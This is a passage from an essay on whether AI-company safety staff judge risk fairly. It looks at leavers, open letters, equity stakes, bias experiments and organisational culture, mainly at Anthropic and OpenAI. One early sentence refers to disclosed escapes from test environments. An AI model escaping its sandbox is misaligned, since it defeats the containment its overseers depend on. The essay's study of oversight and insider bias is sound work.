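People who leave a company still remember what they saw there, but they no longer spend every day with its staff and may have less money at stake. If what they saw was reassuring, it should still reassure them after they leave. If many leavers become alarmed soon after they go, something other than the evidence was probably keeping them calm or quiet. Some nuclear weapons scientists publicly disagreed with their laboratories only after retiring. But people who resign were often already unhappy. Some leavers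 also keep their shares, and their new friends and employers may influence them just as the old ones did.

The most direct test comes when private evidence becomes public and outsiders can judge whether it would have changed their own minds. The disclosures of summer 2026 supported insiders who had been more worried than the public. They would count against any insider who had known about the escapes and still assured outsiders that the test environments were secure. But companies usually choose what to disclose, and hindsight can make a warning seem clearer than it was.

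### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Stanciuc points out that Coxon, in his posts on X, considered both companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that competitive pressure would make companies cut corners.

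Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to align superintelligence, that is, to ensure that AI systems far more capable than humans behave as people intend.

Hubinger's reply is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety staff gradually come to think the danger is small. Critics cited by Axios suspect that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. That might explain why a company would describe its models as dangerous, but it explains less well why a senior employee admitted, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

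Capture could also change what an employee thinks her company should do about the danger without changing how great she thinks the danger is. She might come to believe that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so her own company should do it first. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly. According to Marks, developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals.

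Private evidence is a weaker defence of this belief about rivals, because Anthropic's staff can study their own unreleased models but know much less about what OpenAI or a Chinese company will do. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought the suspicion of rivals was sometimes excessive.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But they proposed different remedies, as the blogger paddo points out in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to slow down without halting training. paddo's conclusion that they disagreed only about who should be in control goes too far, because two people can agree about a danger and still honestly disagree about whether a ban would work. Amodei also said that an extra year or two to improve alignment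 could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). A leader who cared only about his company's revenue would be unlikely to argue for that.

Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's decision to stay do not show that either man's judgement was distorted. Two people with the same beliefs and values could make opposite choices because their work differs. A pretraining researcher who resigns stops making the company's models more powerful, while an alignment researcher who resigns stops trying to make them safe. Marks wrote that he stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

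Coxon also had little time to absorb Anthropic's culture in his four months there. It would be more useful to know what he and Hubinger each said, when they joined, would make them leave.

### What silence shows

Employees of AI companies who say nothing in public about the danger may think it is small, or they may be afraid to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that some of them feared retaliation, and that broad confidentiality agreements prevented employees from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names. The signers asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators.

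Safety researchers disagree about how candid employees should be in interviews. Some defend caution, arguing that a large company lets staff speak to journalists only if it trusts them to avoid embarrassing headlines, and that a researcher who ignores this may lose permission to give interviews. On this view, audiences should assume that anyone who represents a company is holding something back.

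Critics of this caution reply that many listeners don't make that assumption. If a safety researcher talks cheerfully about technical progress, listeners may conclude that the experts have the situation under control, even if the researcher privately wishes every company would stop. Some critics think researchers who are not allowed to say so should resign and explain why in public. Defenders answer that a press office's rules reveal little about how a company makes safety decisions, and that insiders may still influence those decisions. On either view, a researcher's cheerful interview is poor evidence of what she privately believes.

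Speaking up became easier in July 2026, when 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reproduces the list of signatories, with 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Coxon and Hubinger both signed by name, so The Algorithmic Bridge was not quite right that Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before he resigned.

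A signature shows little about whether someone is willing to disagree with their employer. Amodei signed the statement himself, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has urged its employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics. If they defer to him, the 533 signatures from Anthropic represent far fewer independent judgements.

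The other employees' views are just as hard to know. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees two months later, so around nine in ten probably did not sign. Some may have opposed the statement, and others may never have read it.

The anonymous signatures are more informative. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names from a statement that leaders of their industry had publicly endorsed. Some may have wanted to avoid public attention, but others may have feared consequences at work. Employees with that fear would probably be even more reluctant to express a view their bosses rejected.

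One way to test whether employees are silent because they are constrained is to see what happens when speaking becomes safer. Those who had been holding back might speak once a few others had, while contented employees would have little new to say. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, called the response to Coxon's posts a "preference cascade" of this kind. Coxon had written that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press but express fear in private. A few days later, Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

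These statements suggest that at least some people had been understating their fears. But only a handful of current employees publicly agreed with Coxon in the first few days. Hubinger and Marks had already signed the July statement, so their replies are weaker evidence of a cascade than replies from people speaking out for the first time.

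## Equity, vesting and motivated judgement

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his stock vested, but most of his former colleagues own shares. Owning shares can affect a safety insider in two ways.

Marta might knowingly support a dangerous release to protect her shares, which is constraint. Or she might sincerely find the reassuring test results more convincing than she would if she owned no shares, which is financial capture. Financial capture works through motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion they want to be true, usually without noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), and argue that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

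The threat of punishment might deter someone who knowingly hides a danger, but it has little effect on someone who believes she is being honest. Researchers can tell these two cases apart by asking people for a private estimate and paying them to be accurate, which gives anyone who was only pretending a reason to report what they believe.

### Two sides of a motorcycle accident

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly made one person in each pair the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other the driver. The two had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they failed, they had to accept the award of a judge who had read the same material.

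The judge had awarded $30,560. Before bargaining, each plaintiff and defendant guessed the award and could earn a small bonus for a close guess, so exaggerating could only lose them money. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the plaintiffs' guesses were still almost twice as high as the defendants' on average.

In a further experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested when the bias arises. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case. Others read it and made their guesses first, then learned their side just before negotiating. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. According to Autor's (2006) lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the hypothesis behind the design was that people find it easier to read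 evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect, though they considered the replication a success overall. The difference they did find arose because participants gave more weight to the legal arguments that favoured their own side.

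Warning people about the bias didn't help. Participants who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were not. Babcock and colleagues got better results by asking half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Among those who made lists, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by about $4,700 on average, and 4 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among the other half, the gap was about $21,800 and 35 per cent failed to settle.

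The participants were students playing for small sums or for points towards a grade, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports self-serving judgements of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. A harder problem for the comparison with equity is that the plaintiffs had both a side to argue and money to gain, and the experiments can't show which distorted their guesses.

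### Auditors and advisers

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate the effect of loyalty from that of money. They began with auditors, who check a company's accounts for investors but are paid by the company. They gave 139 auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms five invented cases in which the rules offered no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Nine people withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

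The difference is modest, but one sentence of instructions produced it, and the auditors had no real client to please. They also had reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

The second experiment used 112 members of the public. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of an invented company, and each had an adviser. Everyone read the same information. After reporting to their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private valuation and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the figure chosen by a panel of professors. On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

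The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some might get a reward from the client afterwards. How advisers were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. Even those on a flat fee, who could gain only by being accurate, gave valuations that favoured their client's side. In a third experiment every adviser received the flat fee, and the gap between the two sides appeared again. It made no significant difference whether advisers had chatted with their clients beforehand or never met them.

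Taken at face value, these results suggest that an insider who refused equity but kept her job would remove only a small part of her bias, because she would still be working for one side. Moore and colleagues suggest that money may be less dangerous than working for one side. Someone paid to argue for a client's position can tell herself she did it for the fee, so she needn't believe it. Without the fee as an excuse, she may resolve the awkwardness by coming to agree with what she said.

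But the second experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay, because there were only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, and the payments were only a few dollars. Nobody has run the experiment with a stake of several million dollars.

The advisers also underestimated their own bias. Those working for buyers thought on average that their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were about $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the third experiment, 57 per cent of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of that figure, but only 25 per cent were.

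### Optimism inside Google

Google unintentionally ran a less artificial test. From April 2005 it let employees trade in internal prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a given event happens. A contract's price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. Employees traded in play money, which gave them tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. They could bet, for instance, on whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use Gmail.

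*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed the trades of 1,463 Google employees up to September 2007. Prices overstated the chance of outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. The error was larger on questions with two possible answers, where the better outcome for Google traded at an average price of 46 per cent but bets on it paid off only about 20 per cent of the time.

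The optimism rose and fell with Google's share price. The day after a 2 per cent rise, the bias was about 4.4 percentage points larger, but the increase disappeared within a day or so. A small rise in the share price is almost no evidence of whether one team will meet its deadline, so the extra optimism more likely came from improved mood than from new information.

The optimistic bias appeared in questions about things employees controlled, such as deadlines and office openings, but not in questions about demand for Google's products. Demand should matter at least as much to a shareholder, so this pattern doesn't fit the explanation that owning shares made the staff optimistic. Neither this paper nor its successor, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), *Corporate Prediction Markets*, compares employees by how many shares they owned.

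Some of the optimism may have been deliberate. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that people working on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success and tended to earn lower returns. These traders may have been overconfident, or they may have wanted managers to see a high price, since Google displayed prices on the front page of its internal website. But a wish to impress managers would not easily explain why optimism changed with the stock market.

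If capture were the cause, optimism should grow with time at the company. At Google, the newest employees were the most optimistic, and the bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period. That looks more like selection, or inexperience in a first job, followed by learning. But Google's traders found out every quarter whether they had been right, while an insider who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe may never get such feedback.

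Employees who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to make similar bets. Google moved its American staff to new desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could check whether like-minded people had simply ended up together. An employee's bets showed little correlation with those of people she would sit beside three months later, which suggests that neighbours were influencing each other.

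### What Anthropic's employees own

The sums at AI companies are far larger than anything in these studies. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its staff of about 5,300 held equity worth an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Three months earlier, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of up to $405,000 for senior software engineers, who would need more than a century to earn $44 million at that rate.

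The average is misleading, because a few people own much of the total. The seven founders each have a stake worth about $19.9 billion, or $139 billion in total, and at least 400 early employees have $100 million or more. If the $232 billion includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million, or less than $11 million without the 400 early employees. A recent recruit may have much less, and may lose most of it by leaving before it vests.

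Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An employee with $44 million in shares could therefore sell $4.4 million at once and $15.4 million later, but she would have to keep at least $24.2 million in the company whose risks she may be assessing until the remaining restrictions end.

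Suppose she thinks that delaying a release would cut the share price by 2 per cent, which would cost her $880,000. If speaking up makes a delay 10 percentage points more likely, her objection costs her $88,000 in expectation. That is a lot of money, but only 0.2 per cent of her stake, and someone who took the job to prevent a catastrophe might pay it without much hesitation. A more drastic proposal would be harder for her to support. If she thought that abandoning the race to build superintelligence would cut the share price by 90 per cent, a campaign that made abandoning it just one percentage point more likely would cost her $396,000 in expectation.

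Her shares also give her a reason to prevent accidents that would damage the company, since a model that caused a public disaster could cost her much more than a delay. They give her much less reason to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people, or that would hurt careful and careless companies alike.

The calculation describes a person who knows what her objection would cost her, but motivated reasoning doesn't require her to work this out. Finding the thought of a delay slightly unpleasant would be enough to make her look a little harder for flaws in the case for one.

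Fore writes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that such large financial incentives may make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the company's mission. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, which could be worth more than $100 billion in total. A founder who keeps 20 per cent would still have about $4 billion, and a 2 per cent fall in the share price would reduce that by $80 million.

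Anthropic also encourages its staff to donate to charity. As one employee described it in 2025, the company matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later employees one to one, on up to a quarter.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days or lose even their vested equity. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

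Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. When the exit terms became public the next month, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. The company dropped the condition, told former employees they could keep their equity, and released them from the promise unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

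OpenAI also had leverage over former staff through its control of share sales. A private company's shares have no public market, so employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. In some of OpenAI's earlier sales, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity each, but former employees could sell only $2 million. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would treat both groups equally. In an October 2025 sale, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

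These terms are evidence of constraint rather than capture, since a former employee who signed and then said nothing may have been as worried as Kokotajlo. But the threat could also influence people still at the company. An employee who knew that criticising the company might later cost her most of her savings had a reason to hope there would be nothing to criticise.

Anthropic's listing makes this kind of pressure harder to apply. Once the restrictions on sales end, employees will be able to reduce their stake by selling shares to the public, without waiting for the company to organise a sale. Many may not want to sell while the price is rising.

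### Should a safety insider take the shares?

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A commenter on the post asked why he was taking equity at all. Carlsmith was going to help write the principles that shape the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and the commenter thought anyone in such a job should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training or deployment was unsafe.

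The reader's argument depends on the premise that equity distorts judgements about safety, and Carlsmith largely accepted that premise. He replied that shares can bias a person's beliefs, and that even without bias, the best decision for a shareholder may not be the best one for the world. He added that refusing equity would not completely remove the problem, because an employee might also avoid making trouble in order to protect her salary. Carlsmith would have a conflict even before his shares vested, since he could expect to own them if he stayed.

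An Anthropic employee who held equity was less concerned. They reported arguing inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and hadn't noticed any influence from the shares. They admitted to other biases, and thought that colleagues' opinions, a secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of being in the know had far more effect than the shares did.

Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is weak evidence that it isn't there. The experiments in which advisers misjudged their own bias by millions of dollars support this objection. They also give some support to the employee's ranking, because the advisers' role biased them while their pay made no measurable difference. The employee may well be right that the shares matter less than the job and the people, but can't establish this by introspection. A further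 commenter argued that the influence of colleagues is a reason to guard against both biases, not to ignore the smaller one.

Another defence of taking equity is that donating it could do enough good to outweigh the harm from biased judgement. The employee who described the matching scheme had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity. Carlsmith thought that many people who share his values should be glad that some Anthropic staff had accepted equity, depending on how much they give and to whom. He also acknowledged that he wanted some of the money for himself and his family. One critic answered that there is no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends before the money is spent.

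Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and the matching scheme can make it larger. Suppose an early employee with $44 million pledges half. If Anthropic adds three dollars for each of hers, her chosen charities stand to receive $88 million. If the match shrinks with the value of her gift, a 2 per cent fall in the share price would lose her $440,000 and the charities $1.76 million. If she cares as much about the charities' money as her own, she has more reason to fear a delay than a colleague who keeps everything. She may also find that motive easier to accept, because it doesn't look like greed.

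Some commenters argued that equity can make an employee's warnings more credible, because they go against her own interests. An employee who argues for a delay can tell colleagues that it will hurt her shares as well as theirs. This is sound reasoning, but it only helps when she objects. Equity also makes her reassurances less credible, because they serve her interests, and if the shares have biased her, she will object less often.

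The commenter who suggested this advantage doubted that it would work on the public. Outsiders often can't tell what is in a company's interest, and many already think that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. To them, a shareholder's warning may sound like advertising. The commenter thought it better to have no visible conflict of interest when making public statements. That matters most for someone like Carlsmith, whose opinion outsiders may one day want to rely on. A spouse's shares could raise the same doubts.

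Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now and to consider giving it up later if his role or the situation changed. He was unsure what the general rule should be, including whether companies should pay safety staff in cash. Waiting could bias his judgement, because by the time he reconsiders, he may own the shares and have spent months or years among people who own them too. In the bargaining experiments, people judged the case more fairly when they formed their view before learning which side they were on. An insider could apply this finding by writing down, before her first shares vest, which events would make her sell or leave.

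## How organizations shape their members' beliefs

An insider who turned down every share would still work among colleagues with settled views. Newcomers learn and adopt an organisation's norms and beliefs through a process that organisational researchers call socialization. In *Toward a Theory of Organizational Socialization*, John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein (1979) argued that how an organisation brings people in affects whether they accept a job as they find it or try to change it. Some organisations put recruits through formal courses as a group, with set steps and a timetable, while others let each person learn alone on the job. The result also depends on whether newcomers have an experienced colleague to copy, and whether the organisation welcomes the beliefs they arrive with or tries to strip them away, as an army does at boot camp. Van Maanen and Schein expected people to change a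 job most if they had nobody to copy and the organisation welcomed them as they were.

Marta's company welcomes her worries about AI, and hired her partly because of them. According to this theory, she should feel free to challenge the company. But the welcome may also make her less wary, because she hears that she and the company already want the same thing, whereas a recruit at boot camp knows that somebody is trying to change him. Marta also has colleagues to copy. The first safety researchers at AI companies had to invent their jobs, but someone who joins in 2026 learns from people who already have a habit of deciding when a check is complete enough.

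*The People Make the Place* (Schneider, 1987) explains how an organisation's staff can come to agree with each other over time even if nobody has changed their opinions since joining. People apply to places they think will suit them, employers choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider called these steps attraction, selection and attrition.

Jennifer Chatman's *Matching People and Organizations* (1991) used a design that could detect both processes. She followed 171 newly hired auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms. On arrival, each auditor sorted 54 short descriptions of workplace values by how much they wanted each one in an employer. Senior staff sorted the same descriptions by how well each one fitted their firm, so Chatman could calculate how closely each recruit's values matched the firm's. She measured the match again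 about a year later and recorded who left.

Chatman found evidence of both processes. Recruits who spent more time with mentors and at the firm's social events came to match the firm better. Those who matched it well at the start settled in faster, were more satisfied and stayed longer. However, Chatman didn't control who went to the social events, and recruits who were warming to their firm may have gone to more of them. Her auditors were also reporting what they wanted from a workplace, and evidence can't easily prove such preferences wrong, as it can a safety insider's estimate of a danger. A similar study of AI companies would therefore also have to allow for insiders who changed their estimates because they learned more about the danger.

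### What bankers do when they think about banking

A person's professional identity might also change her behaviour within minutes of being brought to mind. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank. Half answered questions about their jobs and half about everyday matters such as watching television. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which results could earn them $20 each. The group asked about everyday matters reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected from honest reports, while the group asked about their jobs reported winning 58.2 per cent. Questions about work had no such effect on people in other industries.

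Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo ran the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty (*Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, 2019). Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks expecting an embarrassing result may have refused to take part. Research on AI companies could have the same problem, because the companies most confident in their culture have the least to fear from letting researchers in.

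Even if the original result is right for that one bank, it concerns small lies that people knew they were telling, so it doesn't show that a professional identity changes what they sincerely believe. The two studies' conflicting results are also a reason not to treat "bankers" or "AI company staff" as having a single culture.

### When the company's success serves the mission

At a company whose stated purpose is to make AI safe, employees can see commercial success as a means to that end. Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in late 2022, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) that he hoped to help decide how the company would put its models to beneficial use. He found that it had mostly settled on "boring use cases" such as automating customer support. The reasoning was that these would bring in revenue, which would help the company raise more money for bigger models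 and more research.

Once an employee accepts that chain, a gain for the company counts as a gain for the mission, and commercial arguments take on moral weight. If Marta asks for six more weeks of testing, a colleague who wants to release the model on time can sincerely say that she is delaying safety research. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively. That is an analyst's interpretation, not a measurement of what employees think, but the reasoning depends on several premises that can be examined separately.

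One premise is that good safety research requires the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026) restated this view when it set out its research institute's agenda. The premise has some force, because a researcher can't study a behaviour in a small model if only the largest models show it. It supports giving careful people access to advanced models wherever they work, but it doesn't establish that a particular company has to build such models, or build them sooner.

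Another premise is that revenue pays for safety. Suppose Marta's company can win a $50 million contract by releasing its model before her team has finished checking it. If the company spends 5 per cent of its revenue on safety research, $2.5 million of the contract goes to that research and $47.5 million goes to everything else, including more powerful models. An employee who thinks only of the research will overestimate how much the contract helps safety, because she leaves out the risk of releasing the model before the check is finished and the effect of spending the other $47.5 million.

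Commercial success is also supposed to bring influence. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But each further contract may add little influence, because governments already listen to a company worth more than $1 trillion and are unlikely to listen much more if it gains another customer.

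The argument fails unless the company is willing to give up some of its advantage when safety requires it. According to CA23, Anthropic's strategy is to reach the most capable AI it can control and then pause, using its lead over rivals for alignment research. The same critique predicts that this lead will be less than a month. There is some evidence that Anthropic accepts losses for its principles. *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the company gave up a $200 million order from the US Defense Department over a conflict of values. But refusing one customer is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

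If all these premises are true, an employee who welcomes her company's success has reasoned well. The premises could have been true when the company was small, though, and become less true as it grew. A colleague could find out whether her view still depends on them by asking her which commercial gain would be bad for the mission. If she can't think of one, she has probably stopped treating the company's success as a way to advance the mission.

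### Company researchers, academics and the public

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics and the rest worked elsewhere. They were asked whether AI would come to do AI research itself, and what would follow. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Interviewees also tended to say that their colleagues agreed with them.

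Participants offered several explanations for this divide. Company researchers described leaders who raised the subject themselves and encouraged staff to discuss it, which sounds like socialization. One attributed the divide to evidence, saying that people inside the companies had seen how fast models improved and how often objections proved false. Some pointed to selection, since "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. Sceptics noted that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

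Academics are not a neutral comparison either. One professor called scepticism a cultural habit of academia, and another participant said that an academic who talked about runaway AI progress might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher who becomes more confident about rapid progress after moving to a company may be absorbing the company's culture, or may no longer feel academia's pressure to be sceptical.

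Field and colleagues interviewed each person once, so they couldn't see whether anyone's views changed. The four former company researchers held mixed views, perhaps because their old colleagues' influence had worn off or because they had never quite agreed and left for that reason. The sample was also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who accepted came through personal contacts or recommendations.

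People's views on AI risk may differ greatly before any company hires them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up only about 9 per cent of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship programme. Still, a company that recruits heavily from such a group will have staff who were unusually worried before they joined. The least worried experts also knew the least about ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas might cause worry, or being worried might lead people to learn them.

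Anthropic has surveyed its own staff on a much larger scale. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to employees and US adults. The samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). By 2030, 91 per cent of staff but only 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. When the researchers entered people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1 per cent among staff and 5.4 per cent among the public.

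The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. The researchers concluded that the groups probably differed in their experiences of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the labour market. Staff do seem to get more from AI, since 59 per cent of them said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of US adults who use AI at work.

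Experience is a plausible explanation, but a survey taken once can't distinguish it from selection or socialization. People who expect AI to transform science are more likely to apply to Anthropic and to stay. US adults also differ from the company's engineers in education, occupation and much else, so comparing the two groups can't show what the engineers would have believed had they worked elsewhere. Roughly a quarter of the staff answered, and they may not be typical. The headline questions were about progress and the economy, so even if employment had clearly changed people's answers, that wouldn't show it had made them less worried about danger.

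### Anthropic's culture as it grew

Anthropic's leaders work to build a shared culture among staff. Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40 per cent of his time on company culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*). The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), describes his essays, his long memos on the company's messaging system and his twice-monthly talks to all staff, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post credits these essays, memos and talks with establishing "a constellation of beliefs".

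The company also selects staff for cultural fit. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic interviews candidates separately about culture, looking for people who put the safety mission first, have small egos and can handle complex problems, and that it steers away those who don't fit. The site also says that the company encourages staff to challenge its leaders openly. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and 2023, 80 per cent were still there after two years, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. The higher rate could reflect careful selection, successful socialization or unvested shares.

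Vendrov's memoir gives some idea of how this felt to a junior employee when about forty people worked in the office. At lunch, someone said they were all there because they were worried about AI destroying humanity. A teammate answered that some of them just wanted to build cool things, and after an awkward pause the subject changed. Within weeks Vendrov had doubts about the company's alignment research, but he put them aside because his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he was too fond of his own grand theories. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. He knew she was right, but he found his colleagues persuasive and couldn't win any arguments with them.

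A newcomer who loses every argument to clever colleagues has some evidence that they are right, but she should also expect to lose if they have spent years rehearsing the case for what they do. Vendrov kept his doubts, so his account is a better example of pressure to agree than of a change of belief. He wrote it from memory more than three years later, and warns that it favours emotionally intense moments and is only one person's experience.

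Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and humans at the centre, and that it had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. Neither account shows whether individual employees changed their minds.

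Hiring can change the prevailing view in an organization even if none of its members change their minds. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. Even if all of Vendrov's forty colleagues had stayed, they would have made up less than 1 per cent of the staff by September 2026. Suppose a company has 500 early employees, 80 per cent of whom would oppose a risky release, and then hires 4,500 people, 30 per cent of whom would. Opposition falls from 80 to 35 per cent through hiring alone. An early employee who did become less worried in those years could also have been influenced by thousands of new colleagues.

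### A before-and-after study

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question people before they joined and keep questioning them afterwards. They could survey safety-minded applicants to several AI companies once hiring decisions are settled but before anyone starts work. The sample should include people who declined offers and people who were narrowly rejected. Everyone would estimate the same dangers, say how much risk a company may impose on the public, and judge hypothetical release decisions. The researchers would repeat the questions every six months for perhaps three years, including with anyone who left. Most people who quit do so quietly, although Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew 159 million views (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*).

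Suppose people who join an AI company lower their average estimate of the probability of some danger from 30 to 18 per cent over two years, while similar people who don't join lower theirs from 30 to 25 per cent. Public news might explain the 5-point fall that both groups share. The other 7 points would be an estimate of the effect of joining, though private evidence could account for some or all of it. Companies could help separate the effect of evidence from that of company culture by assigning mentors at random. If newcomers with access to the same internal reports moved towards their own mentors' opinions, the reports would be a poor explanation for the differences between the newcomers.

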